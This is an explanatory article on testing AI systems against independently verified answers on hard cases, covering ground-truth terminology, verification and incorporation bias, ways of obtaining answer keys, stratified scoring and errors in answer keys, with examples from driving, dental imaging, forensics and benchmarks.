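# Checking AI reliability on hard cases against independently verified answers

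## What is an independently verified check on hard cases?

An independently verified check compares the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system with correct answers that people obtained without the system's help. A check on hard cases uses inputs on which errors are more likely, such as blurred images, rare objects or questions that take several steps to work out. Testers choose these inputs because a system can be right on nearly every clear, ordinary input and still be wrong on many difficult ones. Much of the vocabulary comes from aerial surveying and medicine, where people compared instruments with independent observations long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

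Suppose a tester wants to know whether a driving system can read street signs in bad weather. The tester photographs a sign up close on a clear day, then photographs it again in fog from much further away. The system receives only the foggy photograph and returns "speed limit 80". The sign reads 60, so the tester marks the answer wrong. The tester can do this even if nobody could read the foggy photograph, because the tester has already seen the sign up close.

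Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) did something close to this on a large scale in *ACDC*. They recorded video while driving around Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, then drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS readings to match the two sets of frames. Professional annotators labelled 4,006 of the poor-visibility images pixel by pixel, using 19 classes, including signs. In the first pass, they labelled only what they could identify beyond doubt in the poor-visibility image. In the second, they used the clear image of the same scene and the original video to fill gaps and correct mistakes. Each image took 3.3 hours on average. The clear image presumably helped most with fixed objects such as signs and buildings, since a pedestrian in the fog would be gone by the time the car returned.

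### Ground truth and the reference standard

The correct answer in such a test is usually called "ground truth". The term comes from remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface with instruments on aircraft and satellites, where it once had a fairly literal meaning. NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) describes work at a farming site in Texas. An aircraft carried a scanner that recorded heat as shades on film, but the scanner had no internal reference signal, so nobody could tell what temperature a given shade stood for. Crews on the ground therefore measured the temperature of bare soil, a reservoir and painted plywood panels just before, during and just after the flight. They plotted the density of the film at those spots against the measured temperatures, which gave them a curve for converting shades elsewhere on the film into temperatures.

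The origin of the phrase "ground truth" is less certain. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, found it in CIA documents on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964, at least one of which used it as though readers already knew it. Woodhouse thinks a military origin is most likely but found no conclusive proof. An older sense, "fundamental truth", goes back to a poem of 1833. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, mention in passing that the term comes from meteorology, but Woodhouse's archival evidence is more reliable.

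Researchers have long been uneasy about the word "truth" in "ground truth". Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term had already fallen into disfavour, partly because mistakes in collecting the data had sometimes made the "truth" false. In studies of water temperature, even a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the flight overhead was critical. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that every answer key reflects human choices. One of their examples is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% right. When the investigators merged the types into 5 coarser ones and retrained the model, the score rose to 92%. Neither key is mistaken, and the choice between them depends on what the people planning a landing need to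 tell apart. Similarly, a tester must decide whether "some speed limit or other" counts as a correct reading of the speed limit sign.

Medicine uses the more modest term "reference standard". *STARD 2015*, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. Tejani and colleagues want researchers in medical imaging to replace "ground truth" with "reference standard". There is a case for keeping both terms with separate meanings, using "ground truth" for the correct answer to a case and "reference standard" for the procedure that establishes it. The text painted on the sign is the ground truth, and walking up to read it is the reference standard. The procedure can go wrong, for instance if the tester walks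 up to the wrong sign, but the correct answer stays the same.

### What "independent" requires

*Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, an abstract on mapping from satellite images, states that the key factor in any accuracy assessment is the method of determining the ground truth independently of the satellite data. In practice, independence rules out several sources of answers.

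Most obviously, the answer key needs to be independent of the system under test. The system's output can influence the key indirectly, a problem methodologists call incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates this with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The study checks the prediction against whether the patient had surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the X-ray influences the outcome used to judge it, and its accuracy looks higher than it is.

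Another AI model is not an independent check if it learned from the same labels as the model being tested. If the people who labelled the training images regularly mistook one kind of sign for another, both models will tend to repeat the mistake, and a tester who compares them will find that they agree on the wrong answer.

The answer should also come from a judge who has not seen the system's output. Someone who has just heard "80" is more likely to see an 80 in a foggy photograph. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to report whether the people establishing the answers had seen the test's results, and whether the people running the test had seen the answers.

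Blinding the judge is still not enough if the judge and the system rely on the same poor evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, either the answer key came from a person reading the same image the software had analysed, or its origin could not be established. Dental X-rays miss much of this disease. In one series of human cadavers, a single digital view showed 27% of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination. When an X-ray does not show a lesion, the dentist and the software both miss it, and the software's answer is marked correct. Detecting that error requires information the software did not have.

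The same review illustrates how much the choice of answer key may matter. One commercial product found 92.3% of diseased teeth when the answers came from people reading the same X-rays. In another evaluation, where specialists read three-dimensional scans without knowing the other results, the figure was 47.9%. Alkhattab and Bokhary offer the pair only as an illustration, because the two evaluations also differed in size, design and patients, and the change of answer key may not explain the whole gap. They also point out that a reading of the same image is a perfectly good answer key for a narrower claim, such as that the system matches a careful person reading that image. It is not adequate for a claim about whether the tooth is actually diseased.

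An independent answer can still be wrong. The three-dimensional scans are independent of the X-rays, but they too miss about a tenth of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination.

### Kinds of hard case

The foggy photograph is an example of a degraded input, one that has lost information from the scene through fog, darkness, blur, noise or compression. Testers can often measure the degradation. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) uses scenes recorded in a fog chamber at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres, which gives three known levels of difficulty.

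A sign can also be clear but hard for the system because the training data contains few or no signs like it. Examples include a temporary sign at roadworks or a design from another country. Engineers call such an input "out-of-distribution". Other inputs are clear and familiar but difficult to reason about. Three parking notices on one pole may all be easy to read, but a driver still has to work out whether it is legal to stop there at six o'clock on a public holiday. A case can be hard in more than one of these ways.

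Questions that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for a model. Several recent comparisons use a rank correlation, which is 1 if people and models find the same items hard in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) covers code deliberately made confusing. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the correlation with human programmers was about 0.24 to 0.30. Models specialised for coding or for following instructions showed no statistically significant correlation. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 on a newspaper word puzzle, with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. These correlations are real but weak, and they come from two narrow tasks.

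Asking a model to pick out the hard cases does not easily solve this problem. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), larger models were not reliably better at judging which questions students find difficult, and tended to agree with one another instead. A tester who includes only cases that look hard to a person will probably miss some on which the system fails, so it makes sense to also sort cases by measurable conditions such as visibility.

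Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a system's training or testing and the cases it meets in use. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* deliberately created one by training on clear weather and testing on fog, rain and snow. An AI system's calibration is the match between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. A well-calibrated system correctly reads about nine in ten of the signs it reads with 90% confidence. Abstention means declining to answer or passing the case to a person, as when a driving system reports that it cannot read a sign.

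### The check in five steps

1. Say which cases matter in use. A system for motorways in Finland and one for city streets in Spain will meet different hard cases, and a score means little until someone has said which it is for. Medical researchers build this in at the start. The University of Bristol's guide to QUADAS-3, a 2026 tool for judging studies of test accuracy, has reviewers state their question and then define the ideal trial for answering it, all before they assess any actual study.

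2. Collect hard cases of those kinds. It helps to work from a grid, so that no condition drops out by accident. The dataset in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) crosses four types of route with three kinds of weather and three kinds of difficult light, and with one ordinary-light condition added it comes to 25 scenarios. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches of video where the fog or rain was intense, and took their test images from different places than their training images, so that a model could not score well by having seen the same street before.

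3. Establish the answers by another route. For a sign this may mean a visit, or a clear photograph. It can also mean starting from the clear photograph and adding the fog by computer, as in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), where the artificial foggy images keep the labels of the clear originals. Whatever the route, the tester should write down how and when each answer was obtained. Somebody may have replaced the sign between one photograph and the next.

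4. Run the system without showing it the answers. That includes indirect glimpses: the clear photograph must not be in the training data, and the system should not be able to look up the speed limit from the photograph's location, unless it will have that help in use. Sakaridis and colleagues published the labels for their training images but withheld those for the 2,000 test images.

5. Report the results by difficulty. Testers put cases of similar difficulty into a group, or stratum, and score each stratum separately. Suppose a system reads 99% of 900 clear signs correctly and 50% of 100 foggy ones. Its overall score is 94.1%, which gives a driver in fog no warning at all. Reporting of this kind is far from routine: of the 44 dental studies, Alkhattab and Bokhary found that 7 broke down their results by the size of the lesion. The report should also count abstentions, since a system that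 declines every foggy sign makes no errors on them and gives no help with them either.

Most of this procedure would work just as well for moral judgements. A tester can say which situations matter, collect difficult ones, keep the answers hidden and report the results by difficulty. The third step, verifying the answers independently, is harder. Suppose an AI system advises a nurse that it would be wrong to tell a patient's family about a diagnosis. The tester can confirm the diagnosis and what the patient asked for, but can't check in the same way whether telling the family would be wrong. What, if anything, could serve as the answer key, and how would the tester know it was right?

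## Where do verified answers for hard cases come from?

It helps to see how testers get an answer key for hard questions of fact before asking what could serve as one for moral judgements. An answer key for hard cases seems paradoxical, because if careful people cannot judge a case, then presumably nobody could know the right answer.

A case is hard only relative to the evidence someone has, as with the foggy speed limit sign. A tester can therefore know the answer to a case that no one could solve from the system's input alone. The tester may have seen the input before it was degraded, used a better instrument, waited to see what happened, set up the situation personally, or asked experts who had more information.

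### Making an easy case harder

The easiest way to get verified answers for hard cases is to start with a case whose answer is known and make the input harder without changing the answer. For example, a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" as it is darkened or blurred. Altering images this way can take a few lines of code. Swingler's *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* describes 14 ways to degrade a photograph, each in 30 steps. One imitates darkness by multiplying every colour value by 0.9 at each step. Another blurs the picture by replacing each pixel, at each step, with the average of the five-by-five square around it.

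Text needs more care, because a small edit can change the correct answer. If someone changes the year in a question about a company's revenue from 2015 to 2016, the answer key becomes wrong, and a model's correct answer will no longer match it. In *HARDEN*, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the process while avoiding this mistake. They took 200 cases from each of three existing benchmarks. FinQA asks for calculations from company financial reports. PubMedQA asks for a yes, no or maybe answer to a research question, based on the abstract of a medical paper. ContractNLI asks whether a non-disclosure agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote the input of each case, while the expected answer stayed fixed.

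The method resembles selective breeding. The rewriting model first studies the cases and lists ways to make them harder. For the financial reports, these included adding plausible extra rows to a table and replacing full row labels with accountants' shorthand. Then a separate search begins for each case. The rewriting model produces 11 variants of the input, and the program discards any that fail a set of checks. The model under test answers each surviving variant ten times, and the variant with the lowest average score becomes the starting point for the next round. After four rounds, the program keeps the hardest variant if the tested model does worse on it than on the original. In symbols, the search looks for the input x′ that minimises

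s(x′) = (1/10) Σ Grade(ŷₜ, y),

where y is the fixed expected answer and ŷₜ is the tested model's answer on try t. The score must also stay above zero, since a case that the model never gets right may simply be broken.

Each variant goes through three checks. For correctness, a model lists every fact in the original that the answer depends on, along with exactly what the question asks, and then looks for each item in the variant. For realism, a model compares the variant with a description of real documents of that kind. For FinQA, the description calls for a genuine financial table, typically with at least eight labelled lines. A majority of three votes decides each of these two checks. The third check is mechanical and confirms that the case still runs in the original benchmark.

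One contract shows that a small change can make a case harder. The question is whether the agreement obliges a party to return or destroy some confidential information when it ends, and the correct answer is that the agreement does not mention this. The rewriting model left every operative clause unchanged and only added ceremonial recitals at the top and some names and addresses near the signatures. The largest tested model had answered correctly in all ten tries on the original, but its average fell to 0.3 on the rewritten version.

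HARDEN lowered accuracy on 52.4% of the original cases across the three benchmarks and three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods, in which the same rewriting model saw five hard examples and rewrote each case once. Those methods lowered accuracy on 12.7% of cases without web search and 13.3% with it. On PubMedQA, HARDEN lowered the largest model's accuracy from 76.8% to 37.9%, while the simpler methods raised it to about 82%, perhaps because the rewriting model tended to spell out technical phrases.

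The comparison is somewhat uneven because HARDEN had up to 44 attempts at each case and the simpler methods had one. Picking the lowest of many noisy scores also favours variants that the model happened to get wrong in those ten tries, so part of the drop may be due to chance. The models were tested with their reasoning switched off.

A more serious worry is that rewriting a case may have changed its correct answer. The search favours variants that the model gets "wrong", which can include variants where the model is right but the true answer has changed. The results therefore depend heavily on the correctness check, and the evidence for it is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues showed 40 rewritten cases, half of which the check had rejected, to people screened for having jobs in finance or healthcare. The majority accepted 39 of the 40, so either the check was much too strict or the participants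 overlooked real problems. In a second trial, the co-authors judged a small set of financial cases themselves and agreed on 21. The check matched their verdict on 18 of these, but it passed 2 of the 17 that they considered broken.

Artificial difficulty can also differ from the difficulty a system meets in use. Swingler's fog operator lightens randomly chosen pixels regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides a distant pedestrian and leaves the car in front fairly clear. More careful simulations account for distance. *Cooperative Semantic Segmentation and Image Restoration in Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2019) describes a set of over 10,000 street photographs to which researchers added rain and fog using the depth of each scene. But real bad weather also brings wet roads, headlights and dirty lenses, which a simulation includes only if its programmers thought of them. *WeatherProof*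 (2024) cites earlier research that found a performance gap when developers trained models on synthetic weather. That research concerns training, but it suggests that a score on artificial fog may also be a poor guide to performance in real fog.

### Using a better instrument

A tester can also measure the same thing by a more reliable method than the system has. If a computer classifies a patch of a satellite image as wetland, someone can visit the site to check. If software finds a tumour on a scan, a pathologist can examine the tissue under a microscope.

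The best instruments are often too expensive or invasive to use on ordinary cases. According to Alkhattab and Bokhary's review of dental AI, the most reliable way to confirm inflammation at the tip of a tooth root is to cut out the tissue and examine it. Dentists would not do this to healthy patients to test software. To compare X-rays with tissue examination, the review cites studies of human cadavers and dogs. In the cadavers, a single X-ray on film revealed 16% of the confirmed lesions, and adding a view from another angle raised this to 37%. In the dogs, X-rays revealed 77%. It is hard to say which of these figures is closer to the detection rate in living patients.

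Another study in the review examined 1,508 teeth in living patients and used three-dimensional scans as the answer key. Close-up X-rays found 55% of the lesions that the scans showed. The study could not measure the scans' own errors because it counted their results as correct.

Doctors tend to order a more accurate test for people who already look ill. If only suspicious scans lead to a biopsy, the verified cases will include few patients who looked healthy but were ill. These are some of the hardest cases, and a tester would need to verify a random sample of patients who looked healthy to find them.

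### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions are hard only because they are about future events. The tester records the system's forecast, waits, and compares it with what happened. The advantage over the other routes is that the answer cannot leak into the training data, because it does not exist when the forecast is made.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a probability forecast was. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. The tester needs many such forecasts to check whether it rains on about 70% of those days.

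Waiting for outcomes also gives patients time to drop out of a study. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* covers 34 studies of AI and heart damage after radiotherapy. Only 62% of them included all their patients in the final analysis. If the missing patients were sicker than the rest, the recorded outcomes will look better than the true ones.

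A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a system warns that a patient's heart is at risk, the doctor adjusts the treatment, and the patient stays well. The warning was useful and may have been correct, but a tester who looks only at the outcome will mark it as a false alarm. When outcomes take years to arrive, the developer will probably have replaced the system before the tester can score it.

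### Staging the case

Testers can know the answer to a hard case by creating the case themselves. Forensic scientists have used this method extensively, because in real casework nobody can look up who left a smudged fingerprint. In 2004 the FBI wrongly arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American, based on a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an FBI committee then recommended testing examiners on prints and recording only whether they reached the right conclusion.

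Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, carried out that test with 169 examiners. They collected prints from 21 people under controlled conditions, so they knew which finger had left each one. They made 744 pairs, each with one print of the kind found at crime scenes and one taken deliberately for comparison. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. For the other 224, they searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that were confusingly similar. Each examiner judged about 100 pairs, and some prints had no partner in the set, so nobody could work by elimination. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers (0.1%). They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger.

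In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 156 examiners and a newer, larger database. False matches made up 0.2% of the responses to non-matching pairs, and one participant made most of them. Staging depends on good records. In *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) mention that a file-naming mistake put one print into two non-matching pairs instead of one matching and one non-matching pair. The researchers caught it, but an unnoticed mistake like this would make the answer key wrong.

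People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, and Ulery and colleagues acknowledged that their examiners knew. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this problem by slipping staged cases into its normal work. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe how staff fired guns, marked many of the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen whose marks examiners could not see, and packaged everything like ordinary police evidence. In 51 such cases, examiners never declared a match between items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. For 12 comparisons, the mark was missing or had rubbed off, so the laboratory no longer knew the right answer.

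The same approach can also be used to test software. CSAFE (2025), a publicly funded American centre for forensic statistics, reports a blind test that included the software examiners use to search fingerprint databases. The correct person appeared in the top ten results 41.7% of the time, compared with the 53.4% expected from the quality of the prints.

Some tasks for AI agents have answers that are computed when the task is created. In *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent assembles scientific data, computes and verifies an answer, and writes a question that other agents must answer from the data. The program then analyzes how those agents solve the task and revises it to remove shortcuts. Average accuracy on the resulting materials science tasks was 25.5 percentage points lower than on a benchmark written by people. However, some of that drop could come from errors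 in the answer key, since an AI system also produced the answers and may share misconceptions with the agents it tests.

### Giving experts more to go on

When none of this is possible, a tester can ask people who have more time, better tools or more information than the system, such as the annotators who labelled the foggy Swiss street scenes. The extra information has to match the case, though, and *WeatherProof* points out inconsistencies between the paired photographs in that dataset.

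Experts should have as much relevant information as possible, except for the system's output, because seeing it can make a large difference to the score. Suppose a system reads 100 difficult scans and gets 70 right. If the experts establish the answers correctly without seeing its readings, it scores 70%. If they see each reading first and, being unsure, accept half of the wrong ones, 15 errors count as correct and the same system scores 85%. This effect is probably largest on hard cases, where experts are least sure.

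The system's output can subtly influence the experts' answers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a positive result may lead experts to search the reference images more carefully. If they do, they will find more disease in the patients the system flagged than in equally ill patients it missed. The simplest safeguard is for experts to write down their answers before seeing the system's.

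Incorporation bias, as in the broken finger example, is harder to prevent because doctors need the images to treat the patient. The same article mentions a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faults in shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain. The study's answer key was the doctors' decision to operate. Hiding the images from the doctors would have been dangerous, so the better remedy is a different answer key, such as what the surgeon found on opening the shunt.

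An AI system in routine use creates the same problem. Once doctors consult it, their diagnoses are no longer independent of it, so patient records from that period may not be a fair test of later versions of the system.

### Inputs that no longer contain the answer

A tester may know the answer to a case even when no system could work it out from the input. For example, Swingler's darkening operator multiplies pixel values by 0.9, and applying it thirty times reduces the brightest possible value from 255 to about 11. Because pixel values are whole numbers, the 256 original shades merge into roughly a dozen. If photographs of two signs differed only in shades that merged, the darkened versions are identical, and nobody can tell which sign either one shows.

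Suppose thick fog makes 60 and 80 signs look identical in photographs, and 70% of the signs on the route say 60. A system that always answers "60" will be right 70% of the time without reading anything, and no system can do better from the photographs alone. The right response is to abstain. A tester who marks abstentions as errors would encourage developers to build systems that guess.

Sakaridis and colleagues built this idea into their scoring. They marked part of an image as "invalid" if an annotator could label it only with the help of the clear photograph or the video, or had to correct the first label. In one version of the test, a model gives a confidence for each pixel as well as a label, and gains credit for low confidence in the invalid areas. One model scored 70.0 out of 100 when it claimed full confidence everywhere. Using its own confidence estimates lowered its score to 67.8.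 With perfect knowledge of which areas were invalid, it would have scored 73.3. The markings record only what people could not make out, and a computer might detect contrast too faint for the human eye.

Fingerprint researchers have a similar difficulty. Ulery and colleagues knew whether two prints came from the same finger, but they had no objective standard for whether a smudged print contained enough detail to decide. They could only compare examiners' opinions, which often differed. In the Houston firearms tests, 40.3% of the determinations were "inconclusive". That may have been the right answer for a badly marked bullet, but knowing which gun fired the bullet doesn't show whether it was.

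Researchers also disagree about how to count inconclusive answers. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected to a handwriting study's reported error rate of 3.1% (114 false matches in 3,713 decisions). Leaving out the inconclusive decisions raises the rate to 3.6% (114 in 3,166). The gap is small here, but it would grow with the share of inconclusive decisions. It seems best to report wrong and inconclusive answers separately, and to put cases that nobody could solve from the input in a separate group.

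| Route | Example | Main cost | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an easy case harder | Add fog to a clear photograph | Low for images; more for text, where someone must check each answer | The edit may change or erase the answer, and artificial difficulty may not resemble the real kind |
| Use a better instrument | Examine tissue to check a scan | Expensive, sometimes invasive | Available for few cases, often unrepresentative ones |
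| Wait for the outcome | Compare a forecast with the weather | Time | People drop out, and acting on a forecast can change the outcome |
| Stage the case | Collect fingerprints from known people | Careful preparation and record-keeping | Staged cases may differ from real ones, and people may notice the test |
| Give experts more to go on | Label a foggy scene using a clear photograph | Hours of skilled work | Experts make mistakes, and the system's output may influence them |

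## How far can the resulting score be trusted?

An overall score can hide failures on hard cases even if every answer in the key is right, as in the example of the foggy signs. A score can also mislead if the test contains too few hard cases, testers confirmed mostly the easy answers, the key is wrong, or the system recognised the test.

### Averages depend on the mix of cases

Suppose a driving system reads 99% of clear street signs correctly but only 60% of hard ones, and 5% of the signs in the test are hard. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705, or 97.05%, and the hard signs cause about two-thirds of the errors. A second system reads 98% of the clear signs and 80% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is almost the same, at 97.1%, although it makes half as many mistakes on hard signs. If a foggy winter raises the share of hard signs to 30%, the first system's accuracy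 drops to 87.3% and the second's to 92.6%. Estimating accuracy for a different mix of signs this way requires separate scores for clear and hard signs, not just the overall score.

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) studied why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after early optimism. The two main reasons they found were that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of ill and healthy people and had not kept the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis.

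Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's measured accuracy depends on the range of patients studied. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. A slightly inaccurate measurement will rarely misclassify someone whose true level is 4 or 12, but will often misclassify someone at 6.9. A test therefore looks more accurate when few of the people in the study are near the threshold.

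They illustrate this with an invented test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of the infections and correctly clears 97% of the other patients. In the general population, the same test detects 72% and clears 92%. If a tenth of a family doctor's patients with sore throats and coughs have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected based on the first pair of figures, but a 50% chance based on the second.

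Some researchers try to build difficulty into a single score. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022), in *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System*, sorted film reviews into three groups by how closely they resembled the training data, and gave the least familiar group three times the weight of the most familiar. A correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. The resulting scores were well below plain accuracy, and nine of ten models changed rank on one set of reviews and three of ten on another. Deducting points for errors explains part of the drop, since a model with 90% accuracy would score 0.8 even with equal weights. The changes in rank are more informative because the deduction alone could not have caused them. But the weights are arbitrary, and a reader who cares about different cases still needs the score for each group.

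### Small samples of hard cases

A separate score for hard cases is not much use if there are only a few of them. Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 cases. How high could its true error rate plausibly be? If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest error rate they cannot rule out satisfies

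(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and for 300 cases it gives a bound of 1%.

If only 15 of the 300 cases are hard, the bound for hard cases is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. (The shortcut gives 20%, because the approximation gets worse as p grows.) The perfect score on the whole test doesn't rule out an 18% error rate on hard signs, because a system with that error rate would still read all 15 correctly about one time in twenty.

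To bring the bound for hard cases down to 1%, the tester needs 299 hard cases without an error. A single error in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If 5% of signs are hard, a tester driving around at random would have to collect about 6,000 signs to find that many hard ones. Looking for hard cases deliberately, then weighting each stratum by its share of the cases in real use, takes much less work.

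The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred video frames of the same 15 foggy signs provide little more evidence than 15 cases, since a system that misreads a sign in one frame will probably misread it in the next. The bound also applies only to the kinds of case in the sample, so a test on 299 signs in fog provides little evidence about signs covered in snow.

### Confirming the easy answers and skipping the hard ones

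Hard cases are often expensive to verify, and testers may end up with confirmed answers for most of the easy cases and few of the hard ones. Suppose a system has an error rate of 1% on 900 clear images and 30% on 100 degraded ones. The testers confirm the answers for 90% of the clear images and 10% of the degraded ones. On average, they will find this:

| | Images | Actual errors | Answers confirmed | Errors found |
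|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 9 | 810 | 8.1 |
| Degraded | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 820 | 11.1 |

The measured error rate is 11.1 in 820, or about 1.4%. The true rate is 3.9%.

The repair is to calculate the error rate in each stratum and then weight it by the stratum's share of all the images:

estimated error rate = Σ (Nₛ/N) × (xₛ/vₛ),

where N is the total number of images, Nₛ is the number in stratum s, vₛ is the number confirmed and xₛ is the number of errors found among them. Here that is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. Each confirmed degraded image now stands for ten images, which makes the estimate fragile. One more error among those ten would raise it from 3.9% to 4.9%.

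In medicine, this problem is called partial verification bias. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes an early correction by Begg and Greenes that follows the same logic. It assumes that among patients with the same test result, those whose diagnosis was not checked are ill as often as those whose diagnosis was. If 150 patients test positive, and 80 of the 100 who are checked have the disease, the researcher counts 40 of the other 50 as ill.

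Weighting cannot help if a stratum has no confirmed answers, as happens when only suspicious scans lead to a biopsy. De Groot and colleagues give the example of scans for cancer that has spread from the oesophagus. If the scan shows nothing, doctors do not know where to take a biopsy.

Weighting also fails if the confirmed cases in a stratum differ from the rest in a way nobody recorded. Suppose the testers confirmed the ten degraded images that were easiest to read, and the system got one of them wrong. The weighted estimate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, about half the true rate. De Groot and colleagues point out that testers cannot tell from the data whether this has happened, because the information that would show it is missing. Without any assumption about the 180 unconfirmed images in the table, the tester can conclude only that the error rate in this set lies between 1.1% and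 19.1%. Choosing at random which degraded images to verify avoids the problem, provided the testers don't give up on the ones that are hard to confirm.

Filling the gaps with a cheaper procedure can cause a different bias. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten it had an X-ray, while most of the others got a telephone call about a week later. The study counted both as equally good evidence. However, 181 of the patients who could straighten their elbow had an X-ray, against the study's plan. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown in the whole group, the share of reassuring results that were correct fell below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture safely. They recommend reporting results separately for each reference standard.

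### Mistakes in the answer key

All of this arithmetic takes the confirmed answers to be correct. Suppose instead that a question has two possible answers, that the system is wrong at a rate e and the key at a rate η, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured error rate is

d = e(1 − η) + η(1 − e).

If the system's error rate e is 2% and the key's error rate η is 5%, the two disagree on d = 1.9% + 4.9% = 6.8% of cases. The system looks more than three times as unreliable as it is, and most of its apparent errors are mistakes in the key. A tester who knows η can recover the system's error rate using e = (d − η)/(1 − 2η), but the result is sensitive to η. For the same 6.8% disagreement, assuming that η is 4% gives an e of 3.0%, while assuming that it is 6% gives 0.9%.

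Mistakes shared by the system and the key lower the measured error rate. On a two-way question, the system and the key must agree when both are wrong, so the system's answer is counted as correct. If both are wrong on a share b of the cases, the measured error rate is d = e + η − 2b, where e is the system's true error rate and η is the key's. For example, if the system is wrong on 6% of cases, including the entire 5% on which the key is wrong, the measured error rate is 6% + 5% − 10% = 1%.

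ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image classifiers, shows signs of shared mistakes. Each photograph carries one of 1,000 labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 validation images from scratch, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Under the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the original labellers' habits, so it lost credit on some images and gained it on others. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from a more generous rule that accepts any correct class when an image shows objects from several, as a third of the images do. The new labels aren't fully independent either, because the annotators could see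 suggestions from other models, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them.

Shared mistakes also make a bad answer key hard to detect. Wrong labels are commonly found by training a model on the labels and looking for those that contradict its confident predictions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares this method with human review on a benchmark of scanned documents. Reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. The automatic method put the error rate at only 2% to 6%, because the model had learned the labellers' consistent mistakes and reproduced them with high confidence.

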